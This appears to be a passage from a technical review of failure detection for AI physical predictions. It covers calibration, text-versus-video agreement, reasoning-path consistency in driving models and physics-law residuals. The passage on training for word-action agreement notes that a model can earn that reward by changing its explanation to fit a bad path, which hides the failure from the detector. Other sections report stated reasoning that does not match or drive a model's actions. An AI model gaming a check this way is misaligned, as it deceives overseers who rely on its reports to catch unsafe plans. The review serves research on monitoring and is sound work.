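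The models' internal states contained more information about whether a question was answerable than their answers did. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the internal states of Qwen3-VL 8B to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They trained it on other parts of the test, such as scenes where a wall hides the outcome, so it could not simply learn to recognise shortened clips. On the shortened videos, the classifier had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the training set. It did about as well when the researchers limited the unanswerable questions to those the model had answered anyway. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best network layer.

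They then added the average difference between unanswerable and answerable cases to the model's internal states. When the prompt included the instruction, this raised the share of answerable questions that Qwen3-VL 8B declined from 11% to 54%. Without the instruction, the share rose only from 0% to 1%. The internal signal can therefore affect whether the model declines, but in this model the prompt largely determines whether it does.

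A developer with access to a VLM's internals could use such a classifier as a signal, but it would detect missing evidence rather than unfamiliarity. Tumbling dice, for example, are a common sight, yet no amount of training would enable a VLM to predict how they land after the video stops.

### Overconfidence from step-by-step reasoning

The probability a VLM assigns to the tokens of its answer is a measure of confidence that takes little compute to obtain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) found that this measure gets worse when a model reasons step by step before it answers. The paper tested open VLMs on general visual questions rather than physical prediction.

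The table shows results for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. The score is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if a signal ranks all correct answers above all wrong ones and 0 if the ranking is no better than random.

| Signal | No reasoning | Reasoning when prompted | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
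| Model's own verdict on whether its answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy on single answers rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with prompted reasoning and 80% in the version trained to reason. As accuracy rose, the models' token probabilities became less useful for finding the remaining errors.

Welch and colleagues' explanation for this is that once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final answer is easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not the conclusion is correct. To test this, they took reasoning that mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the answer's probability. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

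Agreement among samples avoids much of this problem, because the model can reason its way to a different conclusion in each sample. With reasoning, agreement improved as a measure on three of the four sets of questions, but not on identifying breeds of cats and dogs, where reasoning did not improve accuracy either. Measuring agreement requires ten full answers per question, and it still misses errors that the model makes every time.

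### Separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

A VLM can be wrong because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly about what it saw. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained VLMs to state one confidence for what they see, v, and another for their reasoning, r. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, 2vr/(v + r), so high confidence in reasoning can't fully make up for low confidence in vision. If v is 0.2 and r is 0.9, the result is 0.33, while an ordinary average would be 0.55.

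A Brier-type reward compares the model's overall confidence with whether its answer is correct. Nobody had labelled whether the model saw each picture correctly, so the researchers estimated this in two ways. They hid 80% of each picture and measured how much the model's predicted words changed, since a description that hardly changes probably does not depend on the picture. They also measured how certain the model was of each word in its description.

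On 13 sets of visual questions, most of them mathematical, training lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-VL 4B from 0.42 to 0.10 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. The best rival method reached an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.69. The ECE was still 0.16 when the researchers trained the model without the estimates of how well it had perceived the picture, so having two confidences was not enough to produce the full improvement.

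They also removed the pictures from questions that depended on them. The original model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70, while the trained model's fell from 0.83 to 0.22. This shows that training can make confidence depend more on visual evidence, although a missing picture is much easier to notice than a subtle change in physics.

### Confidence learned from familiar data

A trained confidence estimate may fail to detect unfamiliar scenes because the model learns it from familiar ones. Training with the Brier score fits a probe's output to the error rate on its training data but does not constrain its output on other inputs. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates are unreliable out of distribution. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that C3's theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

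The 4B model that Xiao and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.03 on questions from the collection that supplied its training data, but 0.34 on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. MMMU-Pro is also much harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference. On another set, about everyday knowledge, the trained model's ECE was 0.02, but the original model was already well calibrated on that set.

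The best reply is that a probe only has to recognise the signs of a failing prediction, not the unfamiliar scene itself. If a generated object changes shape or appears from nowhere, the model's internal features may look much the same in an unfamiliar kitchen as in a familiar one. A probe that has learned those signs from familiar failures could then detect unfamiliar ones. The 50-trajectory test supports this, but only for a narrow range of changes.

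The reply works only if the features contain some sign of the failure. Before it bounces, a superball has the same features as an ordinary ball, so no training method can make the model less confident about it. Ensembles and repeated sampling have the same limit. In scenes that do look different, though, ensembles have an advantage because their models can disagree without having been trained to express doubt.

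### Uncertainty and the two balls

In case A, suppose five models trained on ordinary balls predict rebounds of 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6 diameters. The standard deviation of these predictions is about 0.06 diameters, but their error is about 6.5 diameters, roughly a hundred times as large. Repeated samples from one model would probably also agree with each other.

Even perfect calibration would not identify which objects will behave unexpectedly. If one ball in a thousand is a superball and the rest behave as predicted, a model with 0.999 confidence in every prediction is calibrated but wrong about every superball. If one in ten were a superball, an ideal model would give a 10% chance of a high bounce, and a cautious robot could prepare for it. But the model would give the same warning for every ordinary ball, and a generator that tends to repeat one outcome, like those in the dice test,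 might never show the high bounce.

The first bounce gives the models new evidence, and their predictions for the second may now differ. That difference would warn the robot before the second bounce happens.

In case B, if all five models still predict about 2.5 diameters despite the strange lighting, there is no false alarm, whereas the distance-based detector raised one. If the lighting scatters their predictions, the disagreement will cause a false alarm about any model whose prediction is still right. A probe like C3's could also have low confidence just because the generated colours are wrong. A developer who cares about the bounce should therefore measure the spread in rebound height rather than in pixels, and train the probe on errors in height.

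## Agreement between text and visual predictions

If a video generator has a systematic bias, running it again will usually repeat the mistake, but a text prediction may not share it. A detector can therefore get a text prediction and a visual one, convert both to the same quantities, and treat disagreement as a warning. For a dropped ball, the quantity might be the rebound height in ball diameters. If the text answer is 2.7 and the ball in the video does not bounce at all, at least one is wrong. This check requires neither the correct answer nor a recording of the outcome. However, disagreement does not show which prediction is wrong, and the detector misses any failure that both share.

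Researchers have compared a model's answers to the same question posed as text and as an image. They have also compared its words with a video it generated, and its stated reasoning with the action it then took.

An early check of this kind, *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (TRIP; Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021), used only text. It gave language models pairs of short stories that differ in one sentence. In one implausible story, Ann unplugs the telephone and later hears it ring. A model had to pick the plausible story, find the two conflicting sentences in the other, and name the physical states that conflict, such as whether the telephone has power. Models picked the plausible story up to 78% of the time, but none got all three steps right in more than 11% of cases. A detector that accepted a model's choice of story only when the other two steps were also right would have rejected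 most of the correct choices.

### One question as text and as an image

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 VLMs the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. They called the test REST and scored only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly from the picture, so misread letters cannot explain the differences. The share of questions with the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Most of the models were more accurate with plain text. The colour and resolution of the pictured text also affected accuracy, but the font did not.

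The REST questions cover general knowledge, science and mathematics. *SEEPHYS PRO* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 1,000 physics problems, which moves information from the text into the picture in stages. The table shows the average accuracy of 15 models and of 100 Chinese high-school students, who answered a subset of the problems.

| Form of the problem | Models | Students |
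|---|---|---|
| Everything in text | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Diagram shows how the parts are arranged | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| Diagram also shows the values and labels | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| Whole problem is one image, with handwritten text | 35.8% | 56.0% |

The models lost the most accuracy when they had to read values from the diagram and match them to the right objects. Difficult physics cannot fully explain the errors, because the models also failed on problems they had solved in text. When the whole problem was given as an image, GPT-5.4 solved only 65% of those problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78%. The text answer is therefore usually more accurate, although Qwen-3.5-9B did better with images.

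These tests start from a correct written description of each problem, which a robot looking at a kitchen does not have. If a VLM writes the description from the camera image, any mistake it makes reading the image will also affect the text answer. The comparison is more informative when the description comes from another source, such as a person, a weighing scale or a product label.

### A model's words and its own video

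Some models can both answer questions and generate pictures. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tests them with questions they can answer in words or with a picture, for example by naming a person or drawing him. To compare the two, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) converts a generated picture into a scene graph, which lists objects, their attributes and the relations between them, and checks each fact in the graph against the model's answers in words. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mechanics scenes for questions and video generation but gives the two tasks to different models, so its results cannot show whether one model contradicts itself.

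In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a single model, Cosmos3-Super, on physical predictions in both text and video. One part of the model handles text and another generates video. Each has about 31 billion parameters of its own, and they share only 1.6 billion. When the model generates a video, the text part processes the prompt, and the video part can use the resulting internal states.

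The researchers put every prediction into a common record, which they call a predictive contract. It contains:

- the event, such as whether a ball bounces;
- its magnitude and unit, such as a rebound of 2.7 ball diameters;
- where the object should be at particular times;
- features that should stay fixed, such as the object's size.

The model's written answer supplies one record, T_text. A tracking program measures the generated video to produce another, C_video. A third, T_phys, comes from a physics simulator and equations. The researchers then calculate two distances:

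D_int = d(C_video, T_text)

D_ext = d(C_video, T_phys)

The internal distance, D_int, measures how far the video is from the model's text prediction, and the external distance, D_ext, measures how far it is from correct physics. The function d depends on the scenario. For a bounce, it is the absolute difference in rebound height. If the rebound height is 1.0 diameter in the video but 2.7 diameters in both the text prediction and correct physics, both distances are 1.7 diameters. If the text prediction is also 1.0 diameter, the internal distance is zero but the external distance is still 1.7 diameters.

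Together, the two distances define four outcomes. A detector can measure only the internal distance, so each outcome corresponds to a different verdict.

| | Video matches physics | Video does not match physics |
|---|---|---|
| Video matches text | faithful and correct: success passed | faithful but wrong: miss |
| Video does not match text | unfaithful but correct: false alarm | unfaithful and wrong: failure caught |

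The experiment covered 20 settings in four scenarios: a ball with different values of restitution, a cube on a 25-degree ramp with different amounts of friction, a cube pushed across a table at different speeds, and pendulums of different lengths. The prompts gave the sizes and the physical parameter but not the outcome. The model gave a written answer for each setting and for two rewordings of the pendulum question, and all 22 answers were correct. When the prompts also included a picture, the model finished 19 of the 22 answers within its length limit, and all 19 were correct.

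They then generated eight videos for each setting. A magnitude counted as correct if it was within 25% or half an object's width of the true value, whichever was larger. The table leaves out bounces too small for the tracker to measure.

| Scenario | Correct videos | What the videos usually showed |
|---|---|---|
| Ball should bounce | 1 of 24 | no valid bounce |
| Cube should slide down the ramp | 0 of 24 | cube stays still |
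| Cube should stay on the ramp | 24 of 24 | cube stays still |
| Pushed cube should slide and stop | 2 of 40 | no valid slide, or one of about ten cube-widths at any speed |
| Pendulum should swing | 0 of 32 | no swing, or one that is too wide |

Even the successes are weak evidence that the videos reflect the physics. The cube on the ramp never moved, so the ramp videos were correct whenever friction was high enough to hold it. Both correct videos of a pushed cube were at the highest speed, where the true stopping distance happens to be about nine cube-widths.

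With text answers this reliable, disagreement between text and video would have flagged nearly every wrong video. But this is the easiest case for the detector, because comparing a video with a correct text answer is effectively comparing it with the correct physics. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the text answers mostly matched the physics, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the text is wrong.

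The written answers about pendulums may have been less reliable on the size of the swing than the perfect score suggests. For a one-metre pendulum, the researchers also scored the size of the swing with a looser tolerance of 30%. Three of the eight neutral videos matched the physical value, but none matched the model's own value, so the detector would have raised three false alarms by that standard.

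The study is also limited because it covers one family of models and uses a simulation as its physical reference. A smaller model from the same family, Cosmos3-Nano, made objects move more often but was just as insensitive to the stated parameters.

### Why naming the event works better than stating the physics

Zollicoffer and colleagues also added correct or false descriptions of the outcome to the prompt. When the prompt gave only a friction value low enough for the cube to slide, the cube slid in none of eight videos. It slid in three when they added the correct distance and in six when they added its position at particular times. In the pendulum scenario, falsely stating that the bob would hang motionless reduced the number of videos with a swing from six to three. The researchers conclude that the generator responds to descriptions of what happens but not to the number that determines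 it.

That conclusion is broadly right, but naming the event did not always work. Simply stating that the cube would slide produced no slides. The wording also did not reliably control the size of the motion. When the prompt asked for a swing of four bob-widths, the typical swing was seven.

The friction coefficient reaches the video part through the text part's internal states, but the researchers could not find where its effect is lost. The loss probably occurs because video captions often describe events but rarely mention a coefficient of friction. The phrase "slides down the ramp" matches familiar footage, but to predict a slide from a friction coefficient of 0.2, the model has to compare it with the tangent of 25 degrees, about 0.47. The model can work through that comparison in a written answer, but it writes nothing out when it generates a video.

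Copying the written answer into the video prompt sometimes improves the video, but it weakens agreement as a check, because the video may then repeat an error in the text. Longer prompts can also damage the output. When the prompt included positions and times, seven of the eight bounce videos were corrupted or unusable.

### How shared errors weaken the signal

Suppose a prediction has a yes/no outcome, such as whether a cube will slide, and the text is wrong 10% of the time and the video 40% of the time. The two disagree when exactly one is wrong, so the detector's performance depends on how often they are wrong together. The table shows three possibilities for 100 predictions.

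| Overlap of errors | Only video wrong | Both wrong | Only text wrong | Video errors caught | False alarms on correct videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 4 | 6 | 36/40 = 90% | 6/60 = 10% |
| Text errs only where video does | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30/40 = 75% | 0% |
| Text errs only where video is right | 40 | 0 | 10 | 40/40 = 100% | 10/60 = 17% |

If the text is wrong with probability t, the video with probability v and both with probability b, the detector catches (v − b)/v of the video errors and raises false alarms on (t − b)/(1 − v) of the correct videos. Shared errors therefore cause misses but also reduce false alarms. With t = 0.1 and v = 0.4, balanced accuracy is 90% if the errors are independent and 87.5% if the text errs only where the video does.

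The detector misses many more errors if the text predictions are less accurate. If the text and visual predictions contain the same 40 errors, they never disagree and the detector catches none of them. This is a particular risk in unfamiliar scenes, where both may default to the same familiar outcome. A text model that is wrong 10% of the time overall could be wrong far more often in these scenes.

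Two wrong numerical predictions can still differ from each other, in which case the detector catches the error. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly found that disagreement between language models was most useful when their correct answers matched and their wrong answers varied.

### What driving models write and where they steer

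Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text into actions. Some driving models of this kind write a short explanation and also plan a path for the next few seconds. The path can contradict the explanation, just as a video can contradict a model's text.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models on rare situations such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. They extracted the steering and acceleration described in each model's reasoning and compared them with its planned path. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, the planned path left out at least one described action. When the two disagreed, the described actions usually scored better than the planned ones, so disagreement often indicated a poor plan.

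Raising an alarm at every mismatch between a model's text and its planned path would be impractical. Alpamayo 2 planned the best paths of the ten models, but its text and path fully matched in only 14% of scenes. Cosmos-Reason2 had the highest rate of full matches, 50%, but planned worse paths. A higher rate of agreement therefore does not mean that a model plans better. These results compare different models, so they do not show whether disagreement can identify a single model's worse plans.

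In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with its planned paths, using 150 pairs from simulated drives. Annotators first removed 50 pairs with unreliable reasoning, including 43 in which the reasoning made a claim about the scene that the images did not support. For the other 100 pairs, they judged whether the path matched the reasoning and whether it was safe.

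| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and path disagree | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| Words and path agree | 2 | 72 | 3% |

A detector that flags a path when the text disagrees with it catches seven of the nine unsafe paths and wrongly flags 19 of the 91 safe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. With only nine unsafe paths, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the text and path disagreed in ten.

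The test also doesn't measure whether a detector can tell when the reasoning is unreliable. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the original 150 pairs came with unreliable reasoning, so the annotators removed them before the comparison. A detector in a car would have to judge reliability itself, because comparing the words with the path would not catch a model that wrongly describes a lane as clear and steers into it.

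Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that agreement between a model's reasoning and its action is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to reflect how the model chose the action. They therefore trained a VLM, Pinocchio, to check each link in the chain from scene to description, justification, chosen manoeuvre and path. Its balanced accuracy on held-out examples was 87%.

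They also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was appropriate in 16.9% of the scenes and its path in 15.4%. Both were appropriate in at least 4.6%, so neither was in at least 72%. Comparing the reasoning with the path gives no warning when both have the car driving on as normal. The hazards were artificial and the models had not trained on generated images, so the figures may not apply to real roads.

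### Why a good explanation can be a poor check

Developers usually want a model's reasoning to cause its actions, because otherwise the reasoning does not explain them. But a failure detector that compares text and visual predictions works only if the text does not fully determine the predicted path. If it did, a wrong decision would appear in both, and the two would never disagree.

How often a model's stated decision matches its path is separate from how much the decision influences that path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. When the models stated that they would move left or right, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155. The researchers then rewrote the decision in each model's reasoning and compared how far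 the path moved with how far it moved when they blanked out the cameras. The rewritten decision had 19% of the effect of blanking for Alpamayo 1.5 and 8% to 10% for AutoVLA, so AutoVLA's stated decisions matched its path more often but influenced it less.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that contradictory instructions in the reasoning, such as to brake hard or to accelerate, barely changed the paths current driving models produced when the models could see the scene or had a record of the car's recent motion. It concludes that these models produce words and paths in parallel. The words are therefore a poor explanation of the path, but they may be a more independent check on it. They are not fully independent, because both rely on the same camera images.

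*Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several driving models whose training rewards agreement between words and actions. This may improve the paths if the words are usually right. But a model can also earn the reward by changing its words to fit a bad path, which would hide the failure from a detector that looks for disagreement. A developer who trains for agreement therefore needs to retest the detector after training.

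### Errors in the comparison itself

Disagreement may come from the conversion to common quantities rather than from the predictions. In one of the drives that Yu, Feng and Elbaum studied, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road bent to the right, so the model's path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction in which the car was pointing, which seems to contradict the text. Measured from the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which agrees with the text.

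Language models served as automatic judges of whether the text matched the path. They first received only the path's coordinates, and then also its position in the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding the lane data reduced the number of matching pairs wrongly flagged from 15 to 4 out of 74, and raised the number of real mismatches caught from 18 to 21 out of 26. A smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, still made mistakes by reading the text too literally. For example, it rejected a plan to stop because the car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second.

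The results of Manalu and colleagues may have the same problem. They judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a small move left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction, which might explain some of Alpamayo 1.5's 84 apparent contradictions. The human annotators, who could see the road, found disagreement in only 26% of their pairs, but those pairs excluded the unreliable reasoning and included many other manoeuvres.

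Measurements from video can also be wrong. In the ramp scenario, the cube should have slid 15 cube-widths, but the camera showed only about 4.5 of them, so the tracker could detect that the cube had slid but not measure how far. For the pendulum, Zollicoffer and colleagues changed how they calculated swing size, which altered 72 of 110 measurements without changing whether any clip counted as a swing. Comparing events is therefore more robust than comparing magnitudes, but it would miss a bounce of the wrong height.

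Even a low rate of conversion errors matters. In the case with independent errors, disagreement catches 90% of wrong videos and flags 10% of correct ones. If the comparison gives the wrong result 5% of the time at random, those rates become 86% and 14%. A developer can estimate the rate of conversion errors by running the comparison on recorded videos with correct written descriptions.

### Deciding which prediction to trust

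After an alarm, a robot could stop or use the prediction that is more likely to be right. The text was the better choice in the bounce and ramp tests and in most of the driving disagreements, but a rule that always favours the text would fail when the video is right.

In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to decide whether to use visual predictions when answering multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in a real video. The VLM saw one frame and could ask a separate video generator, Helios, for a clip of a possible future, which it could then accept or reject. It answered 70.4% of the questions correctly, but only 67.2% when the researchers forced it to request a clip for every question, so extra visual predictions can reduce accuracy.

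Zhou and colleagues also selected cases in which the VLM's reasoning and the generated clip conflicted. The final answer was correct in 85% of cases where only the clip was right, and in 82% of cases where only the reasoning was right. When both were uncertain, it was correct in 62%. A model can therefore learn to settle many disagreements, but these figures don't measure how often each kind occurs in practice. The VLM was trained with recordings of what really happened, so this approach also needs labelled examples.

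### A bounce described in words

In case A, a VLM that sees only a picture of the superball will probably predict a rebound of about 2.5 diameters, and so will the video generator. The two predictions would agree, so the detector would miss the failure.

The result changes if somebody tells both models that the restitution is 0.95. The text model can then calculate the correct rebound of about 9.0 diameters. If the generator responds to the number as poorly as Cosmos3-Super did, its video may still show 2.5 diameters. That difference would set off an alarm before the ball lands, early enough for a robot to prepare for the first bounce. However, the alarm depends on knowing the restitution, which the picture does not show. A robot could get it from a product label or an earlier test of the ball.

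In case B, the text and the video should both give 2.5 diameters, so there should be no alarm. The strange colours and lighting could still cause a false alarm if the VLM mistakes the ball for something else or the tracker loses it. The tracker that Zollicoffer and colleagues used finds objects by their colour, so a developer using a tracker like it would need to check that it still works in unusual light.

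## Checks against explicit physical laws

Comparing a model's text with its video can't detect a mistake that appears in both. The equations of mechanics don't depend on the model's training data, so checking predictions against them can reveal some of these shared errors. A detector can compute a law residual, the amount by which a prediction violates such an equation, before the outcome occurs and without knowing the right answer. The residual's main weakness is that many wrong predictions violate no physical law.

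### How to compute a law residual

A check against a law has four steps:

1. **Recover the motion.** Some world models output positions and speeds directly. In a video, a tracking program has to find the object in every frame. For a bouncing ball, *Principia* (2026) takes the moment of impact as the frame near the ground where downward motion turns upward, and the top of the rebound as the frame where it turns downward again.
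2. **Choose the laws that apply.** Momentum is conserved when two balls collide in mid-air, for example, but a ball that hits a wall exchanges momentum with the wall.
3. **Compute the residual.**
4. **Compare it with the measurement error.** A residual smaller than the tracker's usual error is not evidence of a violation.

Free fall gives a simple residual. An object released from rest falls a distance h = ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In three equal intervals, it therefore falls distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the ratio 1:3:5. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measure the departure from this ratio:

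r = √(½ [(d₂/3d₁ − 1)² + (d₃/5d₁ − 1)²])

If a ball falls 1, 3 and 5 diameters in successive intervals, r is 0. If it falls at a constant speed of 1 diameter per interval, r is 0.74.

For a head-on collision between a moving ball and an equally heavy one at rest, the momentum residual is |(v₁′ + v₂′)/v₁ − 1|, where v₁ is the speed before the collision and v₁′ and v₂′ are the velocities after it. Kinetic energy gives a second check. A collision can turn some of it into heat, but ordinary balls can't come out with more than they had, so only a gain counts as a violation. In these invented predictions, the first ball arrives at a speed of 2:

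| Predicted velocities afterwards | Momentum residual | Share of energy gained | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| −1 and 3 | 0 | 1.5 | no |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | no |

Neither law rules out all three impossible outcomes. Gao and colleagues score only momentum in their version of this collision, so the prediction of −1 and 3 would get full marks.

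Energy checks that use speed are sensitive to tracking errors. If a tracker can misplace a ball by one pixel in each frame, a speed calculated from two consecutive frames at 24 frames per second can be off by 48 pixels per second, and kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. For a ball that bounces straight up, a developer can avoid this problem by measuring only the highest points, where the ball is momentarily still and its energy is proportional to its height.

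### Impossible bounces and wrong ones

If a model predicts that a ball dropped from a height of 10 diameters will rebound to 11, the ball would have to gain 10% in energy without a source. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) gives a rebound above the release height, with no added energy, as an example of a physics violation.

The detector should also account for the tracker's measurement error before raising an alarm. If each measured height has a standard error of 0.3 diameters, the difference between two heights has a standard error of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. For a ball dropped from 10 diameters, a rebound of 11 exceeds the drop height by 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be noise. A rebound of 10.3 exceeds it by only 0.7 standard errors and does not justify an alarm.

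In case A, the superball, the model's wrong prediction of 2.5 diameters does not violate any physical law. Conservation of energy allows any rebound between 0 and 10 diameters, because the impact can turn the remaining energy into heat and sound. The correct rebound of 9.0 diameters is also in that range, so both values pass an energy check.

Checking more bounces does not reveal a wrong restitution value. Gao and colleagues estimate restitution from the heights of successive rebounds (√(h₂/h₁)) and from their durations (t₂/t₁), and count a mismatch between the two estimates as an error. If the model predicts rebounds of 2.5 and then 0.625 diameters, with the second lasting half as long, both estimates are 0.5. The prediction passes the check even though the actual ball has a different restitution.

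A detector can use a law to identify the right outcome only if it also has the relevant parameters. If a label gives the ball's restitution as 0.93 to 0.97, the rebound must be between 8.6 and 9.4 diameters, and the detector flags a prediction of 2.5. But anyone with that information can calculate the rebound directly, so the check amounts to comparing the model with a small simulator, as Zollicoffer and colleagues did when they compared generated videos with correct physics. This is still useful if the model also predicts things that the equation leaves out, such as where the ball rolls afterwards.

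In case B, the ordinary ball in strange light, the correct prediction also breaks no physical law, so the check raises no false alarm as long as the tracker can follow the ball.

### Why a conservation law may not apply

The amount of a conserved quantity in one place can change if it flows in or out. In *Learning Under Laws*, Singha (2025) therefore defines the residual for a small region of a fluid as the change in the quantity, plus what flows out, minus what sources inside the region add. Adding up the residuals of neighbouring regions cancels the flows between them, because whatever leaves one region enters the next.

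A test with a single bouncing ball shows the effect of leaving these exchanges out of a residual. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained a small network on 1,000 simulated flights of a ball inside a box. The network takes the ball's position, velocity and spin and predicts, in one pass, their values after a given length of time, up to 64 steps of 0.01 seconds.

They then compared the energy and momentum of each predicted state with those of the starting state. A prediction counted as a failure if its error was in the largest quarter of errors. Averaged over six prediction lengths, the energy residual had an AUROC of 0.80, while the momentum residual had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

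A bounce off a wall reverses part of a ball's momentum, so even a perfect prediction can have a large momentum residual. Gravity also creates a large residual between bounces. In 0.2 seconds of free flight, it changes a ball's vertical velocity by about 2 metres per second, and the balls in this test started at only 1 to 3. A valid momentum check would have to subtract the effects of gravity and the walls, and the walls' effect depends on the ball's restitution.

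The energy residual was useful, but it could flag correct predictions as errors. The walls absorb energy, so a correct prediction that includes a bounce has a residual above zero. With a coefficient of restitution of 0.7, a head-on bounce removes about half the kinetic energy. A developer could reduce these false alarms by counting only energy gains, but that check would miss predictions that lose too much energy.

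Some models satisfy a physical law by design, so the residual for that law can't be used to find their errors. Singha corrects a network's predictions at every training update so that they satisfy conservation laws, and reports that mass balances to machine precision. Such a network may be more accurate, but its mass residual is close to zero whether a prediction is right or wrong.

### One long prediction against two short ones

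Lakshmanan and Chopra's own signal does not require the detector to know which laws apply. It compares one prediction over the full time T with two chained predictions over half that time:

ê(s, T) = ‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖

Here s is the starting state and f is the network. The inner f(s, T/2) predicts the state halfway through, and the outer f predicts the final state from there.

Exact dynamics give the same result whether the motion is calculated in one step or two. A ball released from rest falls 4.9 metres in one second. After half a second, it has fallen 1.225 metres and is moving at 4.9 metres per second. In the next half second, it falls 4.9 × 0.5 + 1.225 = 3.675 metres, which brings the total to 4.9 metres. The results match because the ball's position and velocity at the halfway point determine the rest of its fall.

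The researchers also relate the disagreement to the network's error. Suppose each of the three predictions is off by at most ε, and the true dynamics magnify a difference in the halfway state by at most a factor of L. The long prediction and the second half-length prediction each add at most ε to the disagreement. The first half-length prediction adds at most Lε, because the dynamics can magnify its error over the second half. The total is at most (2 + L)ε. If L is 2 and the disagreement is 0.4, at least one prediction must be off by 0.1 or more.

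A network's predictions can agree with each other and still be wrong. Lakshmanan and Chopra showed this by training two networks only to minimise the disagreement between each network's own predictions, without any correct answers. Both learned to return their input unchanged. The disagreement fell by a factor of about a million, but the error against a conventional solver stayed the same. The comparison is therefore informative only for a network that has learned from correct answers at both the full and half lengths.

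On the bouncing ball, the researchers report a mean AUROC of 0.86 over three training runs for the half-step comparison, against 0.80 for energy. The size of this lead is uncertain because the half-step comparison averages 0.79 in the training run behind the paper's main results.

The method was also tested on a simulated chemical reaction and on gas flows with shock waves. Over the three longest prediction lengths in all three systems, the half-step comparison had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the disagreement among three separately trained networks. This lead also disappears when the half-step figures are averaged over three training runs, which gives 0.77. Even so, the half-step comparison matches the ensemble while requiring only one trained network instead of three.

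The method did worst when the ball's physics changed. The training data had restitutions from 0.70 to 0.95. In one training run, when restitution was between 0.30 and 0.50 and gravity was also outside its training range, the AUROC for predictions 16 steps ahead fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Over three runs, the AUROC averaged 0.59 at 16 steps and 0.43 at 32, so the failure is real, but how many steps ahead it occurs varies.

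Lakshmanan and Chopra think the errors in these cases come from miscounting wall collisions, which the half-step comparison does not reliably reveal. The network also receives no information about restitution or gravity, so it predicts the same flight for a dull ball and a lively one with the same starting state, and its long and short predictions can match even when both are wrong. Likewise, in Case A, a model that treats every ball as having a restitution of 0.5 can have zero half-step disagreement for the superball.

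### Switching to a solver or a physics-based model

After an alarm, a system can replace the doubtful prediction with a slower but more reliable one. Lakshmanan and Chopra set their threshold so that about a quarter of cases go to a conventional solver, which computes the motion from the equations. At the longest prediction length, this reduced the average error by 43% to 52% in the three systems.

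Part of that reduction would occur even if the cases sent to the solver were chosen at random. The experiment treats the solver's answers as exact, so sending it a random quarter of the cases would cut the average error by 25%. When the ball's restitution and gravity were outside the training range, the reduction was within 10 percentage points of that 25% in five of the six tests at the three longest prediction lengths.

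The solver also had the advantage of being given the true restitution and gravity for each flight, which a robot may not know. A robot that assumes a restitution of 0.5 for the superball would get 2.5 diameters from the solver too. A fallback makes sense only if the model is much faster than the solver. On one processor, the networks for the chemical reaction and the gas flow were up to 72 and 26 times faster than their solvers, but for a single ball the solver was so fast that the network saved no time.

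Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Physics-informed Learning using Uncertainty Quantified Port-Hamiltonian Models*, detect unfamiliar situations by prediction error, which can be measured only after an observation. They use physics only after detection. If the error exceeds a threshold set on familiar examples, the system switches to a physics-informed model that it fits to the new observations.

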